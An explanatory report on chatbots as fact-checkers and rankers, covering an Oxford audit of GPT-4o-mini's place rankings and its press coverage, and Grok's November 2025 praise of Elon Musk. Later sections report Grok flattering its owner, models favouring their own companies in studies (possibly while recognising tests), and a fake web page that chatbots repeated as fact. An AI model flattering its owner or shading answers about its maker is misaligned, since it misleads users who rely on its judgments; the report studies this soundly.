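Some of ChatGPT's answers made people's beliefs less accurate. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it was unsure about them. The second result comes from only two headlines, so it is weak evidence that people generally treat "unsure" as a sign of truth.

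People who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were more likely to believe false headlines, even those ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. The answers may not have caused this, because participants chose which ones to view and may have clicked most often on headlines they already found plausible.

Chatbots have since become much better at confirming true claims, partly because they can search the web. In 2026, bots designed by He and colleagues correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines, compared with 15% for ChatGPT in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different headlines, and the newer bots were designed for fact-checking, but the improvement is large. Confirming claims correctly matters on X, where about half of Grok's clear verdicts are "true".

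Search alone did not solve the problem at first. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. The models were graded with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives a rating wrongly or fails to give it when it applies. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3.

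Models designed to reason at length did little better, and web search helped moderately. Scores rose by 233% on average when the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so a model could score well by finding the right article and repeating its conclusion. The models are also old, and the newest dates from early 2025.

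More recent tests give very different impressions of chatbots, depending on what they count as a failure. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports that a test by Forum AI found flaws in 90% of chatbots' answers about the US midterm elections. But Forum AI also counted partisan lean and links to foreign state media as flaws, so the 90% is not a rate of factual error.

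Better accuracy does not make people better at noticing the remaining errors. In He and colleagues' first experiment, participants used both bots, and in the second they chose one. Trust on a five-point scale moved with the verdict in both experiments, including when the verdict was wrong:

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
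|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. People were harder to mislead about false headlines, perhaps because they already had some doubts. The bots may have made mistakes mainly on confusing headlines, so these averages do not show exactly how an error would affect trust in a clear headline.

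Whether such checks help overall therefore depends on how often they are right. Using the first experiment's averages and ignoring unverifiable answers, a bot that is right with probability *p* raises trust in true headlines overall if:

0.93 × *p* > 0.96 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.51

The corresponding threshold for lowering trust in false headlines is 0.37. He and colleagues' bots were well above both thresholds. But even when beliefs improve on average, some people can still stop believing a true report.

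### Learning or deference

It can be reasonable to trust a source that turns out to be wrong. In the first experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT called 22 headlines false, and 18 of them were false. A reader who knew this record would have had good reason to doubt any headline it called false. That reader would have wrongly doubted four true headlines, but would still have done better than by ignoring ChatGPT's answers.

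ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts were also informative, since 13 of the 15 headlines that received one were true. Someone who treated "unsure" as "probably true" and followed the other verdicts would have judged 34 of the 40 headlines correctly, or 85%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts the model's accuracy in the same experiment at 52% because it counts every "unsure" as an error.

But participants did not know how accurate ChatGPT had been, and it might not be as accurate on other headlines. Trust reflects reasonable learning when it matches what people can know about a source's reliability. On X, users usually see one answer at a time and get little feedback on whether earlier answers were right.

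People can also move toward a correct verdict because the AI's evidence convinces them, without deferring to the AI. On Scaling Laws, Rand describes experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland in which chatbots argued for a candidate and moved the other side's voters by about 10 percentage points. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland.

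This suggests that people respond to reasons as well as to the fact that an AI is speaking. But the accuracy of the chatbots' claims did not predict how persuasive they were. Participants were open to evidence but not good at judging whether it was true during a short conversation. A reader who follows the reasons in a fact-check may still depend on the AI for the facts.

The party split over Grok is harder to defend as learning. People can rationally discount a source that seems biased, and Rand points out that they sensibly doubt one that contradicts much of what they know. But Grok is equally reliable on a particular claim whether a Republican or a Democrat reads the answer. If its name makes one party trust the answer more than the other does, at least one of them is giving it the wrong weight.

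All these judgments depend on knowing the truth or having a good substitute for it. Researchers can calculate discernment because they know which headlines are true. They can say that Grok misled people about the airport video because the airport in it was not real. When the answer is not yet known, later evidence may provide it.

A ranking of merit can't be tested this way. If readers moved toward Grok's view that one politician would make a better prime minister than another, researchers could measure how far they moved, but not whether they moved toward the correct answer. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much honesty should matter compared with competence. Asking three experts would not help, since they might disagree for the same reason.

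A fact-checker could still check parts of a ranking, such as whether a politician has a criminal record or whether the ranking follows from the criteria the model gave. Some fact-checks also involve judgment, which may be one reason the professionals agreed on only 64.0% of ratings. For example, they may have had to decide whether an accurate statement was misleading without its context.

A user who has seen Grok correctly identify several fake videos has some reason to trust it about the next one, but that record is not evidence that Grok can pick the best politician. Both kinds of answer come from the same account in the same confident style, so users may carry their trust from one to the other. None of these experiments tested whether they do.

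## ChatGPT's rankings of places and how the news reported them

In early 2026, news sites reported that ChatGPT considered Mississippi the laziest American state and Burnley, Bradford and Belfast the most racist places in the United Kingdom. Researchers had extracted these answers in an audit of the chatbot's biases, not through ordinary conversations with it. One of the researchers, Mark Graham of the University of Oxford, advised people to be sceptical about using such systems to form opinions of communities.

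For *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham asked 20.3 million forced-choice questions of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and much cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They sent the questions between March and May 2025 through OpenAI's API, not the ChatGPT website.

### From pairs to rankings

Each question named two places and a quality, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" A separate instruction, which ended with "You have to pick one," required the model to answer with only the name of a place.

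The researchers wrote 311 such comparisons with three levels of subjectivity. Questions about where people are more beautiful or where there are "better vibes" are highly subjective. Questions about smarter people or better bread are in the middle because they are somewhat related to existing measures. The least subjective questions, such as which country has the fastest-growing tech sector, have fairly well-defined measures.

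Kerche and colleagues left many terms vague on purpose. For example, they asked which country was safer rather than which had fewer murders, so the model had to interpret "safer". They also included qualities that few published lists cover, such as stinginess, so that the model could not repeat a known ranking.

They compared places at four geographic scales and asked about every pair twice, with the order reversed. A group of *n* places therefore needs *n* × (*n* − 1) questions for each quality:

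| Scale | Places | Questions per quality |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 197 | 38,612 |
| States | 50 in the US, 27 in Brazil | 3,152 |
| Cities | 91 in the US, 79 in the UK | 14,352 |
| Neighbourhoods | 73 in New York, 51 in London, 38 in Rio de Janeiro | 9,212 |

That makes 65,328 questions per quality, or about 20.3 million for all 311. The total is large because there were so many pairs. In the main audit, the researchers compared each pair on each quality only once in each order.

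A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other place both times. If the answers conflicted, neither place's score changed. This rule guards against a bias the researchers noticed in early tests, where the model always picked whichever country came first in some questions. A country could score anywhere from −196 to 196.

About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for questions about appearance, stupidity, laziness and stinginess, and least common for questions about safety, corruption and work–life balance. Kerche and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had used human ratings of the model's answers to train it to avoid insulting people, but they could not check this.

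### What a forced choice hides

Suppose that two models must say which of three towns, A, B and C, is friendlier, and that each always names the town to which it gives the higher probability. One model barely has a preference, while the other has a very strong one:

| Question | Probabilities in the first model | Probabilities in the second model | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A 51%, B 49% | A 99%, B 1% | A |
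| A or C? | A 51%, C 49% | A 99%, C 1% | A |
| B or C? | B 51%, C 49% | B 99%, C 1% | B |

Town A wins twice and scores 2, B wins once and loses once and scores 0, and C loses twice and scores −2. Both models produce the same ranking and scores, although a more accurate answer from the first model would have been that the towns are about equally friendly.

GPT-4o-mini did not always name the more probable place, but the researchers' settings brought it close to doing so. They set its temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.1. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each option as often as its probability suggests. With two options, a temperature of 0.1 raises the odds between them to the tenth power:

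- A 51–49 preference has odds of about 1.04 to 1. These become about 1.5 to 1, so the model picks the favourite 60% of the time.
- A 60–40 preference has odds of 1.5 to 1. These become about 58 to 1, so the model picks the favourite 98% of the time.
- With a 99–1 preference, the model picks the favourite practically every time.

The scoring rule would therefore turn about half of all 51–49 preferences into ties, which is a safeguard. But it would hardly distinguish a 60–40 preference from a 99–1 one.

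Kerche and colleagues report that repeating a question produced the same answer 97% of the time, which they call a very high rate of consistency. At the temperature they used, a model with only a 60–40 preference on every question would choose its preferred answer 98.3% of the time, and so would also repeat itself about 97% of the time (0.983² + 0.017² ≈ 0.97). The consistency makes the rankings reproducible, but it does not show that the model's preferences were strong.

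The points system also hides contradictions. The researchers found that GPT-4o and the other models they tested could pick A over B and B over C without picking A over C. If a model picks C over A instead, each place scores 0 and the ranking shows an ordinary three-way tie.

Forcing a model to choose can produce a ranking even for a quality that does not exist. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, used the same scoring method to rank European cities with four other models: Google's Gemma 3, a model from the French company Mistral, and two from public research groups in France and Poland. All four also produced a list of the "applestogliggogistest" cities, a word Kayser-Bril made up.

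The two public models put Stockholm or Vienna at the top of almost any category. Gemma 3 was the only model whose list of the "most stupid" cities tended to reverse its list of the "most intelligent" ones. The other models may therefore rank a city highly because they tend to pick certain names, whatever the question.

GPT-4o-mini did better on a similar check. Kerche and colleagues report that its rankings of neighbourhoods by beauty were consistent with its answers about which were uglier, smellier or more ignorant. At least in those cases, the model seems to have responded to the quality it was asked about as well as the neighbourhood's name.

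### What the rankings showed

ChatGPT generally ranked richer places higher. When asked where people are smarter, the model put every high-income country in the top category and Chad last. No African country except Tunisia and South Africa ranked above the middle. Within Brazil, São Paulo and the Federal District scored far higher than northern states such as Amazonas, where more people are Black, Indigenous or of mixed race. In London, New York and Rio, the model tended to place the most beautiful people in whiter or wealthier neighbourhoods.

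There were exceptions, since Iran came first for poetry, Costa Rica for vibes, and both Nigeria and Brazil ranked high for music. Kerche and colleagues explain the results with five overlapping types of bias:

| Bias | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some places have far more text that is easy to collect, much of it in English | France comes first for "artsy" people, and much of Africa ranks low |
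| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries rank high for "smarter" people |
| Averaging | The model condenses many sources into one impression | Iran comes first for poetry, probably because of poets such as Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | The model repeats a familiar cliché | Costa Rica comes first for vibes, probably because of its slogan "pura vida" |
| Proxy | Something measurable stands in for something that is not | The US and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", probably because of their start-ups and venture capital |

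The researchers acknowledge that these explanations of the rankings are interpretations. They could not inspect OpenAI's training text, and they left statistical comparisons with measures such as income to future papers. The audit also had no benchmark, so it can't show how much of a ranking on a more factual question, such as safety, is bias and how much is accurate.

The five types of bias can also explain opposite results. When there is little text about a country, availability bias can lower its ranking, but averaging bias can raise it if one strong association dominates. The researchers think Nigeria's few world-famous musicians raised its ranking this way. A stricter test would use the available text to predict a country's position before anyone had seen the ranking.

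### OpenAI's objection

Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that particular rankings may shift as OpenAI changes its models, and that forced choices suppress ambiguity and nuance. They used only English and recommend that future studies try open-ended questions. Their evidence that GPT-4o-mini resembles the larger GPT-4o is thin, because they compared the two models on only one question, about which places are more LGBTQ+ friendly. The models' choices on that question differed by 3%.

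OpenAI made some of the same points. In Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries*, a spokesperson objected that research using "forced-choice prompts and older models" doesn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how it behaves now. Eastern Eye's *ChatGPT labels UK's poorer areas as 'most racist' and 'stupid'* repeats a similar reply that OpenAI gave to the British newspaper The Telegraph.

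The objection about typical use is largely right, since few users would ever see ChatGPT rank Chad last for intelligence. The study itself supports this. When the researchers asked ChatGPT on its website for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria. They designed the study's prompt to prevent such answers.

The bias may still appear in ordinary use, but in a milder form. The countries in ChatGPT's long answer were all rich and mostly Western, although this was a single conversation. Trhlik and colleagues placed similar questions inside news articles and essays, and their results suggest that bare questions exaggerate a model's preference for richer countries.

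Some people do demand a single name from a chatbot. One X user, for example, asked Grok whether Modi or Gandhi was honest. Kayser-Bril suggests that companies and public bodies may also be using models to rank CVs or grant proposals, where a slight preference for Stockholm over Naples could affect someone's chances. Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that this has happened and says more research is needed to measure any effects.

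OpenAI's point about older models is harder to assess, because the statement in Axios included no results from newer ones. Kayser-Bril's four models had different training data but produced fairly similar rankings, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.77 (1 would mean a perfect match). The problem is therefore not limited to one OpenAI model, but only repeating the audit could show whether OpenAI's current models share it.

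### How a finding about bias became a list of rankings

The two universities announced the study as a finding about bias. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* opened by stating that ChatGPT favours wealthier, Western regions, and quoted Graham's warning. It did not mention that the model had to pick one place, or which model was tested. It also invited readers to a website where they could look up how "ChatGPT ranks" their own country, city or neighbourhood.

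Some news coverage kept the focus on bias. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, titled its article *Oxford study finds that ChatGPT reproduces global inequalities* (2026). Desmarais (2026), in *‘The Silicon Gaze’* for the broadcaster Euronews, reported that the rankings "skew toward rich Western nations". Desmarais also named the model, 4o-mini, and said that the rankings might change and that the researchers had used only English.

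The Washington Post then built a searchable set of charts and maps from the results. FlowingData, a data visualisation website, credits the charts and maps to Geoffrey Fowler and Kevin Schaul. A message-board thread, *Does ChatGTP diss your American city?*, reproduces a headline from the Post's project. It posed the question of whether people in Pittsburgh are duller than people elsewhere, followed by the answer "ChatGPT thinks so." The phrase "hidden biases" appeared in the line below the headline.

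Any local outlet could turn the national story about bias into one about its own city. Axios, which publishes city editions, used the "study finds" headline in Chicago. Elsewhere it published *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego*, *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* (2026) and *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026). "Secretly" suggests that the rankings are ChatGPT's real opinions and that its usual, more careful answers hide them.

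Other outlets put the rankings first. The technology site Gizmodo published *Researchers Jailbreak ChatGPT to Find Out Which State Has the Laziest People*. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran *Philadelphians are annoying, but we have the best sandwiches and iconic branding*, and Phoenix New Times ran *Chat GPT has hidden biases*, whose headline also included the words "what it thinks about Phoenix and its suburbs".

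The table compares eight of these reports:

| Source | Focus of the headline | What the opening tells readers | Explains the forced choice? | Identifies the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | Bias | ChatGPT favours wealthier, Western regions | No | No |
| Desmarais | Bias | Western, white, male developers and owners shaped ChatGPT's views | No | Yes, 4o-mini |
| Axios, Chicago | Bias | Language models are "just as biased as the rest of the world" | Only in OpenAI's reply | Only as one of several "older models", in OpenAI's reply |
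| Axios, San Diego | ChatGPT's opinion | Language models are biased, including about San Diego's "chill culture" | Only in OpenAI's reply | Only as one of several "older models", in OpenAI's reply |
| Gizmodo | A ranking | Mississippi is the laziest state, "according to ChatGPT" | Yes, as a choice between two options | No |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | A ranking | Philadelphians are "annoying, unfriendly, and stressed" | Partly, as questions about two places | No |
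| Eastern Eye | Labels for places | Chatbots reinforce prejudice against deprived communities | Yes, as "one-word judgments" | Only as an older version, in OpenAI's reply |
| Phoenix New Times | Bias and ChatGPT's opinion | Americans increasingly use ChatGPT for everyday questions | Partly, as comparisons of two places | No |

The reports left out the model's name more than any other detail, and only Desmarais gave it. Most of the reports explained somewhere that the researchers were studying bias. Gizmodo, for example, went on to cite evidence that poorer people are more likely to work several jobs, which contradicts the stereotype in its first sentence. But someone who read only the headline and the opening would have learned that Mississippi ranked first for laziness without learning why that result is unreliable.

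The choice of verb affected how certain the answers seemed. Eastern Eye used "labels" in its headline, which leaves open whether the label is deserved. Its article then said ChatGPT had "identified" Burnley, Bradford and Belfast as the most racist places in the country. People normally identify something that is already there, so this verb frames ChatGPT's answer as a verdict, even though the article criticises the chatbot.

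### Errors in the retelling

Some outlets also misreported the numbers. The Inquirer printed a list of Philadelphia's scores and told readers that those closer to 100 were "more likely". The scores fit Kerche and colleagues' points system, in which each of the 91 American cities can score at most 90. Philadelphia's 90 for sandwiches therefore means that the model chose it over every other city, whichever of the two was named first, but does not show that the model gave Philadelphia's sandwiches a large advantage over New York's.

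The Inquirer also wrote that the city ranks low for barbecue, where its score was −3. A city gains a point only when another loses one, so the average score is 0 and −3 is close to average. The city's first place for "iconic national symbols" comes from a question that makes more sense for countries than for cities. The Inquirer ended the article by telling readers that experts consider the validity "questionable".

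In its Chicago edition, Axios warned that both harmless and damaging stereotypes would "prevail" in models that learn from the internet. In its San Francisco edition, it wrote instead that harmless stereotypes "prevail over damaging ones". Several editions also reported that answers to questions about likability, attractiveness and intelligence favoured richer areas. That claim closely follows Kerche and colleagues' description of earlier research by Manvi and colleagues, but readers would have taken it for a result of the new study.

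Gizmodo used the word "jailbreak", which normally means tricking a model into breaking its safety rules. The researchers designed their prompt to reduce refusals, but they did so by asking the model to choose between two places and answer in one word. The Phoenix New Times wrote that the researchers had covered "hundreds of cities", but the study included 91 in the United States and 79 in the United Kingdom.

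Reporters sometimes added reasons that made the rankings seem more plausible. The Phoenix New Times suggested that ChatGPT might see the city's residents as stressed and annoying because of rush-hour traffic and bad drivers. It introduced the claim about drug use by mentioning the smell of marijuana in the streets. ChatGPT had given no reasons, because the prompt allowed only a name. A reader who found these reasons convincing would be persuaded partly by the reporter but would credit the judgment to ChatGPT.

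News outlets also repeated one another's reports, so each retelling was further removed from the study. The Inquirer took its Zook quotation and many of its results from the Washington Post. Philadelphia Today's *New Analysis Reveals How ChatGPT Views Philadelphia, Its People* (2026) then summarised the Inquirer's report. In Britain, Eastern Eye used comments made to The Telegraph, and Dunya News in Pakistan published nearly the same text as Eastern Eye. DESIblitz, a British Asian magazine, opened its version with the three towns "labelled the most racist places in the UK".

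### An audit that supplied the rankings it criticised

In the University of Oxford's announcement, Graham warned that negative labels for places "can spread quickly and start to shape perceptions". News sites then spread such labels by reporting results that the researchers had published to show this danger.

Many of those labels would have been hard to obtain from ChatGPT in ordinary use. The best-known ones, about lazy and stupid people, also came from the types of question on which the model most often produced a tie or refused to answer when comparing countries. The most quotable rankings may therefore be among the least reliable, although the researchers did not publish a separate rate of ties and refusals for towns.

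Some news reports left out the study's purpose altogether. The American radio station 101.1 The WIZ began its summary with "Researchers used ChatGPT to rank US states by 'laziness'", as if they had wanted to find the laziest state. Further down, it explained that the rankings reflect patterns in the training data and are not objective truths. Zook had said in a University of Kentucky announcement that the project was concerned with "the quiet gaps" where AI overlooks or devalues whole communities.

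Researchers and reporters need examples to show that a model is biased, but they can describe one without repeating the verdict. They can write, "The model tended to choose poorer towns when it had to say where people are more stupid," which includes both the bias and the condition that produced it. "ChatGPT says Bradford has some of the most stupid people" leaves out the condition and attaches the insult to Bradford. The public website and the Post's search tool made sentences like the second easy to write because they organised the results by place.

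Even a short summary can explain how the rankings were produced. In *Mapping ChatGPT's Comparisons of Places*, Kertai described the Post's maps in a few sentences and included the fact that the rankings came from a study in which ChatGPT had to pick one of two places in every question.

Kerche and colleagues propose three questions for anyone who reads a model's answer about a place: who is missing, which measurable facts stand in for the quality being judged, and whether the answer sounds like a cliché. These questions are useful for a chatbot's full answer but harder to apply to a headline that gives only a city and its rank.

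### Chatbots as news sources

Publishers also ask chatbots directly for opinions about places. The Oxford Mail asked ChatGPT for the five worst things about Oxford and began its list with the high cost of living. Beck (2026) reported for the finance site MoneyLion, in *10 Cities ChatGPT Calls the Most Relaxing To Live In*, that calm cities combine few daily hassles, access to nature or a slower pace, and manageable housing costs. Unlike the audit's rankings, that list came with criteria, so readers who disagreed about what makes a city relaxing could reject it.

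These articles use the chatbot in place of an expert or a survey. Columbia Journalism Review's *How journalists can make AI work for them* compares chatbots with human sources and notes that chatbots are always available but cannot be held accountable for their errors. It describes how Mo Tamman of the news agency Reuters talks through story ideas with a chatbot and doesn't expect it "to be right half the time". A reporter who uses a chatbot this way can discard its bad answers before publishing, but an article that consists of the chatbot's ranking passes the answer straight to readers.

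No content analysis appears to have counted how often journalists cite chatbots as sources, or how often they include the prompt and the model's name. Roe and Perkins, in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, analysed 671 British headlines from January to May 2023, but they studied how the press described AI rather than how it cited chatbots.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used detection software to look for articles that AI had written or helped to write. Among ten veteran reporters, the share of such articles rose from zero before ChatGPT's release to 40% in 2025. The researchers chose these reporters because the software had already flagged several of their articles, so the figure does not describe journalists in general. It also covers only AI's role in writing, so it would leave out an article that quoted ChatGPT's opinion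 of Philadelphia but was written entirely by a person.

No one appears to have measured what readers of the place rankings believed, either. 101.1 The WIZ reported that the laziness map had started lively debates online, in which many people defended their home states and others laughed. But people may argue about a ranking because they take it seriously or because they enjoy arguing. The person who started the message-board thread about the Post's charts called the results "extremely unlikely to be accurate" but shared them anyway. To find out whether the coverage changed anyone's mind, researchers would have to compare opinions of Bradford among people who had read that ChatGPT called it racist with opinions among similar people who hadn't.

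## Grok's rankings of Elon Musk, and other rankings shaped by an interested party

Readers had an obvious motive to suspect behind Grok's rankings of Elon Musk, because Musk owns xAI, the company that makes Grok. OpenAI, by contrast, gained nothing when ChatGPT ranked Burnley or Mississippi badly.

### One week in November 2025

xAI released Grok 4.1 on Monday, 17 November. Early versions had been answering a growing share of users on X and elsewhere since 1 November, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). On Tuesday, Musk boasted that Grok was "maximally truth-seeking", as The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human* (2025) recounts.

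An X user asked Grok whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was more fit. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* reproduces the answer, which gave James the advantage in "raw athleticism" but Musk the edge in "holistic fitness". When the user pressed Grok to choose, it named Musk. Another user asked for only one name for the "single greatest person in modern history". Grok named Musk again and listed his achievements.

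Users then tried stranger comparisons. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) reports that Grok chose Musk "without hesitation" over the quarterback Peyton Manning for the 1998 NFL draft. When another user asked whether Musk or a satellite phone would be more useful on a desert island, Grok answered that Musk could "improvise tools from wreckage". Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok called Musk morally superior to Jesus and "a better communist than Joseph Stalin".

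Engadget reports that Musk responded on Thursday by saying "adversarial prompting" had tricked Grok into making "absurdly positive" claims about him. When a user then asked how Musk compared with everyone else in the world, Grok gave a milder answer, placing his intelligence among "the top 10 minds in history".

Moore reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI claims he is fitter than Mike Tyson* that on Friday Grok stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people. Most of the earlier answers disappeared from X. When Engadget asked xAI about the deletions, the company replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

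### How a new criterion produces a new winner

Grok's best-known answers followed a pattern. Each one granted the rival an advantage on the usual criterion and then brought in another criterion that favoured Musk:

| Question | What Grok granted the rival | What Grok counted in Musk's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more fit, James or Musk? | "Raw athleticism" | "Holistic fitness", shown by working 80 to 100 hours a week |
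| Who is smarter, Einstein or Musk? | Relativity and "timeless genius status" | "Applied smarts", shown by building companies |
| Who would win a fight, Mike Tyson or Musk? | At his peak, Tyson would "overwhelm Elon physically" | "Strategy, resilience, and tech innovation" |

Philosophers call this kind of move a persuasive definition. It keeps a word's favourable associations but changes what the word refers to, often by adding "true". Grok's first answer about James included the sentence "True fitness is thriving under unrelenting pressure". This defines fitness by how well someone handles pressure instead of by physical ability, so many overworked executives would count as fitter than Olympic athletes.

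A simple scoring system shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. Suppose that an athlete scores 10 for athleticism and 6 for stamina at work, while an executive scores 4 and 10. If athleticism counts for a share *w* of the total and stamina for the rest, their scores are:

- Athlete: 10*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 4*w*
- Executive: 4*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 6*w*

The athlete wins if *w* is above 0.4, and the executive wins if it is below. The arithmetic is correct either way, so someone who already has a winner in mind only needs to pick a suitable weight. If the favourite trails on every criterion, adding a new one can still put them ahead. In the answer about Tyson, Grok suggested that Musk might "hack the rules or deploy gadgets".

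Fitness has several parts, so an unusual criterion isn't always a sign of bias. A better test is whether the criterion stays the same when the names change. One X user ran a similar test on the claim that population decline caused the fall of the Roman Empire. According to screenshots that Gizmodo describes, Grok agreed when the user attributed the claim to Musk and rejected it when the user attributed it to Bill Gates.

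That is only one pair of answers, and Grok's answers can vary by chance. But the comparison with Stalin also suggests that Musk's name mattered more than the criterion, since being called the better communist would not flatter him. Similarly, some of the models Kayser-Bril tested favoured Stockholm or Vienna on almost any quality.

Users shared the funniest answers, so the published ones can't show how often Musk won. Some reports also made the answers sound more decisive than they were. Engadget wrote that Grok had said Musk would win a fight against Tyson, but in the answer Gizmodo published, Tyson would win "a straight fight" and Musk might only manage an "unconventional upset".

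### Baiting, instructions or training

Adversarial prompting usually means wording a request so that a model behaves in ways its developer tried to prevent. Users did bait Grok, and some demanded a single name. But "Who is smarter, Musk or Einstein?" is an ordinary question, and Musk did not explain what was adversarial about it. The Independent reports that Washington Post journalists also got Grok to name Musk as the world's top human. Baiting helps explain why the answers became so absurd, but it does not explain why they kept favouring Musk.

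Another possibility is that xAI changed Grok's system instructions. 404 Media, in *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'*, described Grok as "seemingly" reprogrammed, inferring this from its answers. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) recounts that Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, had acknowledged an earlier edit to Grok's system prompt that targeted "sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In May 2025, xAI also blamed an "unauthorized modification" when Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa.

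xAI could have blocked comparisons with Musk quickly whether the flattery came from instructions or from training, so the speed of Friday's change doesn't show which was the cause.

Training is a plausible cause, partly because of the timing. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to improve its style and personality, using other AI models to judge its answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also reports that the rate of sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user who suggests a wrong answer, rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. However, a model that agrees too readily with its users does not necessarily flatter its owner, and most of these users had not suggested that Musk should win.

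The dates do not fit perfectly either. Early versions of Grok 4.1 were already answering some users at the start of November, but The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025) reported on 21 November that users had noticed the pattern "over the past week". The delay could mean that something else changed in mid-November, or only that few people had used the early versions.

Grok may also have favoured Musk without being told to. In experiments reported in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models which AI system they were. The models then preferred the company behind that system, even when both the system and the company were fictional. The assigned identity also changed how favourably the models rated the heads of AI companies, by a statistically significant amount in three of four comparisons.

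Telling Grok that xAI made it could therefore have been enough to tilt its answers toward Musk. But this doesn't explain why the flattery became so extreme that week. Most likely, xAI changed something, and users' questions then exposed and exaggerated the result. The public evidence cannot show whether the company changed the instructions or the model, or whether it intended the effect.

### What reporters took the answers to mean

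Many headlines about Musk, such as Gizmodo's "Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein", had the same form as headlines about ChatGPT and cities, such as "What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco". But reporters treated Grok's answers as evidence about Grok and its owner, not as serious assessments of Musk.

404 Media wrote that technology companies were "putting their thumbs on the scales" of their chatbots. The Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James* said that the deleted posts had "called into question the bot's objectivity". Alexios Mantzarlis, who tracks the posts that people ask Grok to check, told the Washington Post that there is "no such thing as an ‘unbiased’ AI tool".

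Readers could spot bias more easily in Grok's answers than in the place rankings because they knew who owned Grok, could see that Musk kept winning, and knew enough about James and Einstein to find the answers ridiculous. If Grok had ranked Musk first only among living rocket entrepreneurs, many people would have agreed, and the answer alone would have given them no reason to suspect bias.

The embarrassment may have reduced Grok's authority more for some people than for others. Republicans and Democrats respond differently when they learn that a fact-check came from Grok, and a chatbot is less persuasive when people are warned that it favours the other party.

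### Bias toward an owner that is harder to notice

Finke and Casper looked for a subtler form of favouritism in 21 models from seven AI companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about the companies and used 25 prompt templates to ask the models to discuss them. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

A high score alone would not show bias, because some models are kinder about every company and some stories are less damaging. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for both. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a company's models score 0.60 on stories about their own company and 0.45 on the others, while everyone else's models score 0.50 on both sets. The company's partiality is roughly:

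(0.60 − 0.45) − (0.50 − 0.50) = 0.15

xAI's models had the highest partiality, at 0.148. DeepSeek's scored 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036, and all four results were statistically significant. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

Individual answers could sound reasonable. One prompt gave Claude Opus 4.7 a customer's account of waiting more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem and asked what the user should do about the company. Claude called it "a service quality issue, not a trust-breaking one" and recommended keeping the subscription. Someone who read only that answer could not tell whether Claude would have been harsher about another company.

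The four companies' newest models were the least partial. This may be an improvement, but newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested. Finke and Casper could not determine whether the companies caused the bias deliberately or by accident, or whether the models developed it as a goal of their own.

Favouritism also depends on the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models read a post tagged with an AI company's name, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Estimates from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not change when the company was OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the company was Google.

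### A contest that never took place

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's ranking too. In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website. It described an invented contest in South Dakota and listed Germain first, followed by real and fictional reporters.

Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly good at hula-hooping. The interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched Google for the topic during the interview, and its AI Overview described the invented officers. Her search is a useful check because Germain did not run it.

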